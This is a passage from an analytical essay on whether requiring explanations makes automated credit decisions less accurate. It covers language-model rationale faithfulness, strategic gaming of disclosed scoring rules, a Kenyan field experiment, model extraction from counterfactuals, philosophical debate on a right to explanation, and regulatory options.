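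Siegel and colleagues used a different test on 75 models, inserting a word into a text and, if a model's answer changed, checking whether its explanation mentioned the word. In one example, a model had to judge whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors. Describing a nearby building as "greyish" changed its answer from "can't tell" to "yes", but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping. Larger models did better on such tests. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in two families of open models but no clear trend among commercial ones.

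A model can get a perfect score on the simplest form of this test by repeating the entire input in its explanation. Similarly, a lender could list every item in an applicant's file, which would include the real reasons without showing the applicant which they were. For this reason, Siegel and colleagues prefer measures that reward explanations for mentioning influential words more often than unimportant ones.

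Experiments have given mixed results on whether reasons are more informative when written before a decision. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small models answered questions about a passage, and a judge predicted their answers to other questions about it. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved the judge's predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for reasons written afterwards. But one model's reasoning also improved predictions of the other models' answers, by 18 points on average, compared with 24 for the model that wrote it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage rather than anything specific to the model.

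The same researchers found almost no difference between writing reasons before and after the answer in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which used yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. A weaker judge's predictions improved by 30 points with reasons written first and 32 with reasons written afterwards, and a stronger judge's by 15 and 16. Human participants also predicted better when they could see the explanations.

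A system may write its reasons first and still give an answer that doesn't follow from them. Fang and colleagues gave BioReason-Pro, a model that predicts what a protein does, a database entry that belonged to a different protein. In 53 cases, this entry was the only evidence for a certain function. The model's reasoning cited the entry in all 53 cases and described the function in 23. None of the final answers included the function, although the reasoning was part of the model's input when it produced them.

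A rationale can still help a reviewer find errors. In Elbakian and Carton's experiment, GPT-4 judged scientific claims and quoted evidence for its judgments. The overlap between its quotations and the evidence marked by human experts scored 0.76 out of 1 when its judgment was correct and 0.11 when it was wrong. A loan officer who saw that a model's quotations didn't support a refusal would have good reason to look again, whether or not the quotations caused it.

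### People who have to give reasons

Explaining can change people's decisions too. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with those of expert tasters (a correlation of 0.55). The ratings of students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts' (0.11). Wilson and Schooler argued that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, even if other things shaped their preference, and adjust the preference to fit. The experiment had only 49 participants, and expert opinion is a debatable standard for taste.

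A large replication confirmed a related effect. Alogna and colleagues (2014) coordinated dozens of laboratories in which people watched a video of a robbery and later tried to pick out the robber from photographs. Those who described his face just before choosing were about 16 percentage points less likely to identify him than those who did an unrelated writing task. When they described him straight after the video and chose 20 minutes later, the difference was only about 4 points. The result supports the idea that putting something into words can interfere with a judgement, and that timing matters, although describing a face is different from giving reasons.

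The students and witnesses did not have to defend their answers to anyone, whereas a loan officer might. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on that pressure and concludes that it makes people think more carefully only when they know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, and do not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience must also be well informed, care about accuracy, and judge how they reached the decision more than how it turned out. People who know the audience's views tend to adopt them, and people who learn only after committing themselves that they must justify a decision tend to defend what they have already done.

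More careful thought doesn't always improve a decision. In experiments by Tetlock and Boettger (1989), people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because they felt obliged to use everything they had been told. A language model might make a similar mistake if told to give a thorough rationale, although similar behaviour wouldn't show that the cause is the same. Ge and colleagues gave their gambles to 360 people as well as to the models, but they didn't ask the people for every kind of explanation, so their study can't show whether people and models respond to the request in the same way.

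### Which version made the decision

A language model that decides differently when it writes its reasons first raises a legal question that doesn't arise with a scorecard. Suppose a lender has the model decide all 10,000 applications without a rationale, because this is cheaper, then runs it again with reasons first for the 1,500 people it refused. If the two versions disagree about 6% of all applicants, as in the 1,000-case example, and would each refuse 1,500 of the 10,000, the second run would approve 300 of the refused applicants. The lender would then have a written argument for approving one in five of the people it had turned down.

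The lender could avoid the embarrassment by telling the model that each application was refused and asking it to explain why. The model would probably produce a plausible refusal letter for all 1,500 people, including the 300. But these letters would explain the decisions after the fact, and the lender would have to show that the explanations were faithful. European law requires an explanation of the procedure the lender actually applied, and US law requires the reasons it relied on. On an ordinary reading, both refer to the run that produced the refusal, so reasons from a different run would not automatically satisfy either.

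If the lender makes the model write a rationale for every applicant before deciding, the rationale and the decision at least come from the same run. But an applicant like the 25 whose right answers became wrong could say that she lost the loan because of the duty to explain. The lender could reply that the version without a rationale never decided her case and would have made ten more mistakes per thousand applicants. Proposed rules differ on which version should count. If nobody can switch off the model's reasoning, she couldn't compare the two versions.

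## When applicants act on the explanation

A lender usually tests a model on people who didn't know what the model would reward. Once the lender explains its refusals, some refused applicants will change their records and apply again. The same model may then predict less well because these people have learned how to look creditworthy, or they may have become better borrowers.

### The basic model of gaming

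Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do better at school. If a school admitted pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill their attics with books nobody reads. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues use this example to introduce a game with two players. The decision maker publishes a rule, f. Each person then compares the cost of changing her data, x, with the benefit of a better decision, and makes the cheapest change that works if it is worth the cost. Finally, the decision maker applies the rule to the altered data, Δ(x):

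accuracy = Probability [ f(Δ(x)) = h(x) ]

Here h(x) is the right decision for her original data. The model therefore assumes that changing her data never changes the right decision, just as buying books doesn't make a child a better pupil.

Suppose System B, the scorecard, approves people with at least 600 points, and anyone who knows the points table can easily gain up to 20 points without becoming a safer borrower. People who start with 580 to 599 points will now get loans. The lender can restore its old decisions by raising the cut-off to 620, which only people who start with at least 600 can reach. But a woman who starts with 605 must now gain 15 meaningless points to get a loan she qualified for under the old cut-off. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) reaches the same result in a more general model. If the changes are pure gaming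 and the decision maker plans for them, accuracy stays the same and everyone bears an extra burden.

Hardt and colleagues point out that secrecy is an unreliable alternative, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Secrecy can also add errors. If the lender keeps the cut-off at 620 and hides the points table, the woman with 605 points may not know how to gain the other 15, so the lender refuses a good applicant. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error from hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming, and gives a condition under which it is always above zero.

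### A cause of repayment and a mere sign of it

Suppose two lenders each have 1,000 applicants and base their decisions on a single factor. The first refuses people who apply at night, because such applicants have defaulted more often in the past. The second refuses people with large existing debts. Each lender approves 800 people, of whom 5% default, and refuses 200, of whom 60% would have defaulted.

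Both lenders explain their refusals, and 100 of the 200 people return to each. The first lender's applicants simply apply at noon. The second lender's applicants have paid off a debt, which cuts their risk of default from 60% to 20%. (These figures are invented.)

| | Before disclosure | Time of day disclosed | Debt disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repay | 760 | 800 | 840 |
| Approved and default (errors) | 40 | 100 | 60 |
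| Refused, would default | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Refused, would repay (errors) | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 86% | 90% |

Disclosing the time of day lowers accuracy by two points and more than doubles the number of defaults. Disclosing the debt raises accuracy by two points, and 80 more people repay a loan. For each person who moves from refusal to approval, the chance of a right decision changes by

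(1 − new risk of default) − old risk of default

A refusal is correct if the applicant would have defaulted, and an approval is correct if she repays. Accuracy therefore changes by 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for applicants who apply at noon and by 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 for those who pay off a debt.

Even a real improvement can lower accuracy if it is small. A counterfactual explanation usually describes the smallest change that would get someone approved, so a person who follows it ends up at the cut-off. If the second lender's cut-off were a 50% risk, its applicants might reduce their risk only from 60% to 50%, and each would be 10 percentage points less likely to get the right decision. Fokkema and colleagues prove that acting on such advice always adds errors if the original rule was the most accurate possible and its cut-off is at even odds. The advice moves people from a region where the model's predictions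 were fairly reliable to one where they are no better than chance. Errors also rose in a large majority of their experiments on simulated and real data.

They conclude that this kind of advice is "not reliably beneficial", but the theorem counts both kinds of error equally, and lenders don't. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 25%. Refusing an applicant with a 40% risk is wrong 60% of the time. If she lowers her risk to 25% and gets the loan, the decision is wrong only 25% of the time, so accuracy rises.

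However, even gaming can look good if accuracy is the only measure, because approving everyone would be more accurate than using System A or System B. A lender that wants to know what disclosure costs should therefore look at its losses as well as its accuracy.

### Telling gaming from improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference by what happens to the real outcome:

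improvement = average outcome after people respond − average outcome before

A rule encourages improvement if this number is positive, and gaming otherwise. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that prefers job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages improvement. If good programmers merely contribute more, applicants can add contributions without gaining skill. The company may see the same correlation in its records in both cases. They prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as working out which factors cause which.

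Applicants may change a factor that is only a sign of risk by changing its cause. Checking whether each factor is itself a cause therefore isn't enough to tell whether an explanation will encourage real improvement. Overdraft fees, for example, may be only a sign of strained finances. But if the easiest way to avoid them is to spend less, a lender that counts them could encourage people to become safer borrowers.

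The weight on each factor also affects how applicants respond. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, imagine a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 marks each to the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test only and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework only. Cheating then earns more than studying if only the test counts (3 marks against 2), but studying earns more if both count equally (4 against 3). Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever some rule that never penalises higher marks can produce the effort a teacher wants, a weighted sum of the marks can too. A lender therefore doesn't need a complex model to give applicants good incentives.

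Disclosure can also discourage useful behaviour. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern that families may avoid food aid if a child-welfare tool counts receiving it as a sign of risk.

People who are close to approval may be the most tempted to game the system. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), they always choose an easy trick that might fail over a harder improvement that would work. People further from the cut-off choose improvement only if it isn't too hard.

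When many people follow the same advice, it can stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) considers an employer that tells rejected programmers either to earn a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Free tools can generate daily GitHub activity automatically. If many applicants use them, activity will no longer indicate skill, the employer's next model will stop rewarding it, and people who followed the advice will be rejected again. A master's degree teaches skills, so later models will probably still reward it. König and colleagues recommend advising people to change only things that cause the outcome.

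A US lender can't fully adopt this recommendation just by rewriting its letters, since it must state the actual principal reasons even if they are only signs of risk. It would have to remove those factors from the model, which could reduce its accuracy as other limits on the model can.

### The experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested these ideas on real people. Digital lenders in Kenya judge applicants partly by how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what an app predicted about them. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, for 1,557 participants.

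The researchers first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call they received. This showed how hard each behaviour was to change. Payment affected the number of texts sent 49 times as strongly as it affected the number of people called during working hours. Changing behaviour was also about twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

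The researchers then assumed that people respond to a rule like this:

new behaviour = usual behaviour + reward per unit ÷ cost of changing it

They used this equation to build "strategy-robust" rules, which should predict well even after people respond to them. For instance, the standard rule for predicting income added about 0.6 cents for each call made and deducted 0.4 cents for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.1 cents, because people can easily change how many texts they send.

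In the final stage, participants received messages offering up to 1,000 shillings if the app made a particular guess about them, such as that they were high earners. Some learned only which guess would earn the reward and how much it was. Others also saw the formula in plain words, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls, and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn. The researchers had registered their plan to vary this information in the AEA RCT Registry.

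People who saw the standard income formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 18 fewer texts than they did in weeks without incentives, though either change could be due to chance. Across all formulas, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction, compared with 39% when the formula was hidden.

The table gives the typical error in dollars, meaning the gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known their true characteristics. (The measure is the root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight.)

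| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. Disclosing it and switching to the robust rule at the same time raised the error by only 9.3%, compared with keeping the standard rule hidden. For someone already using the robust rule, disclosure would raise the error by 11%.

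These figures may overstate how much disclosure usually reduces accuracy. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in an online appendix that they preferred targets for which the two methods gave clearly different rules, a criterion they added after registering their plan. This favoured rules that were sensitive to gaming. The appendix also reports that, among people whom the researchers had never paid to change the individual behaviours in a rule, the standard rule's error was $5.12 with the formula hidden and $4.68 with it shown, so disclosure didn't raise the error. The estimate with the formula hidden is imprecise, but participants in the main result may have benefited from practice that ordinary loan applicants wouldn't have.

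The experiment also measured only gaming. Making more phone calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so disclosure could not produce the kind of improvement that the second lender saw when its applicants paid off debts.

### Evidence from lending

Björkegren and colleagues knew of no earlier field test of such rules, and no one seems to have replicated theirs. There is also no direct evidence from established credit scoring. US lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s and still rely on scores, so disclosure evidently hasn't made the scores useless. But every lender has the same duty, so there is no obvious comparison group to show how accurate scores would be without it. Much of a US credit file also comes from other lenders, so applicants can't easily fake their payment records.

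Phone data are easier to fake. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. He apparently learned the lender's rule from its decisions, without an explanation. The story shows that secrecy can fail, but one fraud is little evidence of how ordinary applicants respond to a refusal letter. The theory is of limited help here. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) concedes that research in this field "remains far from being applicable in real social settings".

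### One letter and many letters

A refused applicant learns much less than the Kenyans who saw a whole formula. A US notice may name factors without numbers, and a European counterfactual may reveal only one way to get approved. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models this kind of partial disclosure, in which the decision maker may reveal part of a rule but must not rule out the true one. The Kenyan experiment tested only full disclosure and no disclosure, so it can't show how much a single refusal letter changes behaviour.

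The number of people who receive explanations also limits how far accuracy can fall. If a tenth of the lender's 1,500 refused applicants won approval by gaming the model, 150 decisions would change, and accuracy could fall by at most 1.5 points.

Recipients could learn far more by pooling their letters. Suppose a linear rule uses ten numerical factors, and each letter states the exact minimum balance or income needed for approval. Combined with the recipient's own data, each letter gives one point on the boundary between approval and refusal, and ten letters are generally enough to calculate the whole boundary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) likewise shows that a small number of well-chosen queries can recover a linear model's exact parameters.

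A tree ensemble like System A isn't safe from copying either. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents a method that reconstructs tree ensembles exactly from the closest counterfactuals. Günther and colleagues likewise found the closest counterfactuals informative for trees of any depth. An approximate copy may need fewer guarantees. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020), 500 queries were enough for a close copy when the attacker knew something about the data's distribution.

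The lender sends three times that many refusals, but real applicants would find it harder to copy its model. An attacker with access to a model can choose which records to test, whereas applicants have only their own. They also receive explanations only for refusals, which *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes as the more common and more difficult case. US notices would reveal even less. A broker who collected thousands of detailed European explanations could probably copy the model much more closely, then coach clients or sell the copy to a competitor.

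Honest applicants could also use a copy of the classifier. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) points out that it would let people estimate their chances without formally applying or handing over sensitive data. This would help borrowers whose credit scores may fall each time they apply.

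## Whether people are owed an explanation at the price of accuracy

A duty to explain decisions doesn't always make them less accurate, but when it does, the extra errors affect people. Philosophers disagree about whether a right to an explanation can justify those errors. In studies that made people choose between accuracy and explanation, their choices depended on who they were and what the decision was about.

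### Who pays for the lender's switch

When the lender replaces System A, the tree ensemble, with System B, the scorecard, it wrongly refuses 50 more good payers and approves 50 more people who will default. In return, all 1,500 people it refuses can get clearer reasons. The lender loses money on the extra defaults, though it may recover some through higher interest rates, and the borrowers who default end up with debts they can't repay.

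The 50 extra refusals are a net figure, since 250 good payers lose a loan and 200 others gain one. The 250 receive a clear explanation of their refusal, but they will probably never find out that System A would have approved them, because the lender no longer runs it.

Applicants don't know in advance which group they will be in. For a randomly chosen applicant, the switch raises the chance of a wrongful refusal by 0.5 percentage points (50 in 10,000). She also has a 15% chance of being refused and getting clearer reasons. If she cares only about these two things, the switch benefits her as long as clearer reasons are worth more than a thirtieth as much to her as avoiding a wrongful refusal (0.5 ÷ 15). But this calculation averages over everyone, and a good payer who is refused because of the switch could still ask why she should lose her loan so that other people get clearer explanations.

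### Vredenburgh's argument for a right

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is people's ability to have a say in the rules that govern them, adapt their behaviour to those rules and get mistakes corrected. Her argument has four premises:

1. People have a right to a protection if it guards a weighty, widespread interest against a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and comes at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
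2. Informed self-advocacy is a weighty interest when people can't realistically avoid a powerful institution, and opaque decisions threaten it.
3. Explanations protect this interest better than other kinds of information.
4. Their cost is tolerable.

It follows that such institutions owe people explanations.

She defends the third premise with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. This was evidence of possible discrimination but not an explanation. His father, a retired lawyer, knew enough to file a complaint. Most rejected applicants have no lawyer in the family, so they would also need to know why the employer considered the test relevant.

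Vredenburgh would let a complex model make decisions as long as simpler rules can explain them. She cites an Australian system that wrongly told people they owed the government money. The system spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, although many welfare claimants had seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own files.

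If this approach worked for System A, the lender could keep its accuracy. But a simple summary may misdescribe a thousand trees, and Vredenburgh accepts that some systems will be hard to summarize accurately. The right to explanation she defends rules out such a system if it distributes harms or entitlements, the stakes are high, and people have no chance to learn how to satisfy its rules. She treats credit as an entitlement, so on her view the lender might have to give up System A even though System B makes 100 more errors.

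One of the 250 good payers could object that this loss of accuracy is not tolerable to her. Vredenburgh might reply that clearer reasons also help people reverse wrongful refusals. System B wrongly refuses 850 good payers. If clearer reasons enabled an extra 50 of them, about 6%, to overturn the decision, System B would leave no more good payers without a loan than System A. Whether 6% is realistic depends largely on how many refusals result from incorrect data that an applicant can disprove.

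Institutions could also spend money on explanations instead of accepting more errors. Vredenburgh wants them to provide experts free of charge, like the caseworkers who once told welfare claimants in Indiana which document or signature was missing. After the state automated the process, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call.

### Dignity, power and correcting errors

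Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, reviews several other arguments for explanation. The philosopher Chan argues that doctors can't respect patients' dignity and autonomy unless they can explain a diagnosis or treatment. Lazar argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that this power is legitimate only if it meets certain standards of procedure and authority. On this view, explanations help to meet those standards, so they would matter even if every decision were the best possible one.

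These arguments don't depend on better outcomes, so greater accuracy alone doesn't refute them. But they don't establish how many extra errors are acceptable for the sake of an explanation, and a patient whose disease goes undetected also has a serious complaint. Holding institutions to account may not require an explanation for every individual. An institution could publish a system's aims, error rates and biases without changing the model. Buijsman, who has proposed a framework of this kind, thinks it would help people challenge the system as a whole, but not a mistake in their own case.

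Buijsman mainly argues that explanations can improve outcomes, because an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Those whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. Good explanations might keep people alert, although Buijsman acknowledges that the usual kinds have mostly failed to improve decisions. He also concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these problems, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

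Buijsman would therefore change the AI's role. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score highly and sends the rest to employees, who decide without the AI's help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can then get reasons from the employee who rejected it. A lender could likewise have employees decide the applications that System A would refuse, though US credit law would probably still require the lender to explain System A's part in any refusal.

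### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

According to Buijsman, London argued in 2019 that medical AI should be judged by its results, partly because medicine has long used treatments that nobody fully understands. London also cites doctors' duty to prevent harm, since a less accurate system harms patients by missing diseases or causing unnecessary tests. London concludes that putting explainability ahead of accuracy is "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking".

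A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing how it works can still justify the treatment, for example by citing a trial in which the drug helped similar patients. Vredenburgh asks for something similar when she says institutions should state their rules and explain why those rules are appropriate. London could answer that a good test record likewise justifies using an opaque model.

That answer is less convincing for loans. A lender rarely discovers that a refusal was wrong, because it never sees whether the applicant would have repaid. (We know about the wrongful refusals in the running example only because the figures are invented.) An applicant who knows the reasons may be the only person who can point out the mistake. Doctors and patients also generally want the same outcome, whereas a lender can profit while refusing many people who would have repaid.

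Durán and Jongsma defend the use of opaque AI in medicine, but they require more than good test results. A system's outputs must also be reliable indicators for the decision at hand. Buijsman points out that a program predicting criminality from faces would fail this requirement however well it did in tests, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

### Arguments against a general right

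Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases no such right exists. They consider a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason (roughly, that institutions must justify their rules in terms citizens can accept), and a right to a general explanation of a system. In their view, each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to achieve what its supporters want. An auditor looking for discrimination, for example, can compare outcomes between groups without explaining any single decision.

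Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right. Rarity alone doesn't rule out a right, however. Most criminal verdicts may be correct, yet courts let every convicted person seek an appeal because nobody knows in advance which verdicts are wrong. This reply is strongest when providing explanations barely reduces accuracy. If it means other people are denied loans, the number of mistakes that explanations catch matters again.

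Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) challenge Vredenburgh's claim about the loss of accuracy more directly. They argue that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked. These requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria instead of setting them beforehand. They conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still justify detailed explanations in particular cases.

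Choosing a research director is an open-ended decision, while checking whether someone's income is below a benefit limit is not. Lending falls somewhere in between, because the lender knows it wants repayment but has to discover which facts predict it. Cordasco and Véliz's argument therefore applies more strongly to a model that searches thousands of facts for patterns than to a rule about existing debt.

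Another common objection is that people explain their own decisions poorly, so it is unfair to expect more of machines. The jam experiment described earlier supports the claim about people. But US lenders already have to give reasons when a loan officer makes the decision, and Vredenburgh applies her argument to opaque bureaucracies as well as algorithms. Buijsman adds that others can judge a person's stated reasons even if those reasons don't perfectly describe how she reached her decision. The same might be true of a language model's rationale. The objection is therefore stronger against demands to describe a model's inner workings than against demands for reasons that someone can check.

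### What citizens' juries chose

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days hearing experts and discussing whether AI should give explanations even if its decisions become less accurate.

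The jurors chose between three imaginary systems in each of four situations. The first gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. The second gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert, and the third gave no explanation but was more accurate than the expert. The table shows the votes.

| Situation | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
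|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors thought a patient mainly needed the right diagnosis or a suitable kidney. One compared a transplant to a lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know what order the balls came up in. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice, and thought explanations would help people find and challenge it.

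The witnesses may have influenced this contrast. Those for the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke support worker, while those for the other cases were recruiters and criminal justice experts, not people affected by the decisions. The recruitment result also varied by city, with 14 of 18 jurors in Coventry choosing the middle system and an even split in Manchester. Even so, van der Veer and colleagues make a reasonable case against one rule for every field.

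### What larger surveys found

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. When participants were asked only how important it was that an AI could be explained, their average answer was above "moderately important", even for a system described as 90% accurate.

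They then asked people to trade accuracy against explainability on a slider. One end stood for an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable, and the other for the reverse. In a sample of 1,344 people representative of the US population by age, race and gender, the average answer favoured accuracy. But it was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people probably favoured explainability.

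High stakes and scarce resources made people value explanations more when researchers asked about explanations alone. When people had to choose between explanation and accuracy, the same conditions pushed them slightly further towards accuracy. An applicant could therefore sincerely say that a loan decision needs an explanation and still refuse to give up accuracy for it. Nussberger and colleagues warn that defining accuracy in terms of "mistakes" may have made it more attractive. The slider's extremes are also far from the lender's choice between 89% and 88%.

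### What professionals chose

People who have to use a model and defend its results may care more about understanding it. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, asked 40 cost experts at a German carmaker which model they would use to estimate the cost of a design change. Each expert considered 16 versions of the task, for 640 choices in all. The researchers had measured the models' errors on the company's data and told the experts the results.

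| Model | Average error | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with similar past products | 13.8 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 11.0 | 47% |
| Gradient boosting (an ensemble) | 8.8 | 26% |

The experts chose a less accurate model 74% of the time, even though the regression's error was about 25% higher than the ensemble's. When asked directly, they rated explainability only slightly above accuracy (5.7 on a 1–10 scale). Explainability mattered more to them when the estimated cost was far above its target, probably because managers would then ask why. They had a practical need to question the model and explain its results to colleagues, and were not claiming that anyone has a right to an explanation.

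The 20 finance professionals interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* between April and November 2025 ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as fixed requirements, but one said that nobody would use work they couldn't communicate. The researchers ran no statistics on the rankings because the sample was small and not random. Most participants also worked under strict European rules, so their concern for explanations partly reflects existing law and can't independently justify it.

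### What preferences can show about rights

A majority vote can't establish or abolish a moral right, because rights protect people even when the majority would rather not make the sacrifices they require. But Vredenburgh's argument depends partly on people's interests and what they could reasonably reject, and surveys can provide evidence about both. Surveys by Nussberger and colleagues suggest that the interest in explanations is widespread, and the juries suggest that many people would find the loss of accuracy too great in medicine but acceptable in recruitment or criminal justice.

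None of these studies set out to recruit people who had been refused a loan by mistake or without being given reasons, and the two groups might answer differently. A survey closer to the lender's case would ask applicants whether they would accept a 0.5-point higher chance of wrongful refusal in return for clearer reasons if the lender turned them down.

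## Rules for systems that decide differently when they must explain

Lawmakers can choose from at least six rules for systems that must explain their decisions. They can combine some of these rules, and they can apply different rules in different fields, as the citizens' juries would probably prefer.

The table applies each rule to two examples. The lender with 10,000 applicants makes 1,100 errors with System A, the tree ensemble, and 1,200 with System B, the scorecard. The language model gets 860 of 1,000 cases right when it answers immediately and 870 when it writes its reasons first, which changes 60 of its decisions.

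| Rule | Status | The lender | The language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban systems that nobody can explain | An inference from US credit law; some scholars want it more widely | Must use B unless it can verify A's reasons | Must give reasons that pass a test of faithfulness |
| Excuse systems that are much more accurate | Medical law does something similar; lending law doesn't | Keeps A if one point counts as "much" | Has no excuse for omitting reasons, since they raise accuracy |
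| Require one version for testing, use and explanation | Partly law; the full rule is a logical option | Reports 89% for A or 88% for B | Reports 87% only if it always writes reasons first |
| Disclose changed decisions | A logical option | Reports 600 if it replaces A with B | Reports 60 per 1,000 |
| Justify the outcome | A scholarly proposal with some support in European law | Keeps A and argues for each refusal | Can write the argument after deciding |
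| Replace individual explanations with audits | A scholarly proposal; existing laws keep the individual rights | Keeps A and opens it to auditors | Can answer without reasons |

### Banning systems that nobody can explain

None of the lending laws described earlier explicitly bans opaque models. The CFPB's 2022 interpretation of US credit law came close, but the agency has withdrawn it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites a 2022 case in which the CJEU recognised that untraceable AI reasoning can deprive people of their right to an effective remedy.

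A ban gives lenders a reason to use readable models and developers a reason to improve explanation methods. If it forces the lender to adopt System B, the 100 extra errors harm both applicants and the lender. The language model would become more accurate if a ban required it to write its reasons before deciding. But the model might still fail a strict test of faithfulness, since some of the explanations Mayne and colleagues tested were badly misleading.

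The regulator would need to define "explainable" and decide how to test it. Tests of faithfulness can conflict, so a lender could pick one that its model passes. The lender could also call a model readable because a person can plot each of its parts, even if there are 210 of them.

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares banning complex models with allowing them while the regulator controls a simple summary of the model. The summary is a linear formula that approximates the model's scores as closely as possible using a few variables. The regulator sets the formula's weights, and the lender chooses everything about the model that the formula doesn't capture.

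They prove that the middle course serves the regulator better than a ban if and only if

error in summarising the disagreement < error in summarising the regulator's ideal model

The disagreement is the difference between the lender's preferred scores and the regulator's. Each error is the average squared gap left after fitting the best short formula. Suppose the two sides disagree only about how to treat people with a credit line secured on their home. A short formula can capture that disagreement even if the ideal model is very complicated, so the regulator should allow the complex model and control how it treats those credit lines. The summary should therefore use the variables most closely related to the disagreement, which may not be the ones that best describe the model as a whole.

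They tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models were boosted trees with 518 variables, and the simple ones were linear formulas with five. The regulator wanted to narrow the gap in approval rates between minority and other applicants. The files didn't record ethnicity, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. The last column shows how far the predictions were from what borrowers did, so lower is better.

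| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no supervision | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, summary aimed at the gap | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

Both supervised complex models had a smaller approval gap and more accurate predictions than either simple model. In the general summary, for example, the regulator reduced the weight on past late payments, which lowered predicted risk by about 1.1 points for someone whose share of accounts ever paid late was 10 points higher.

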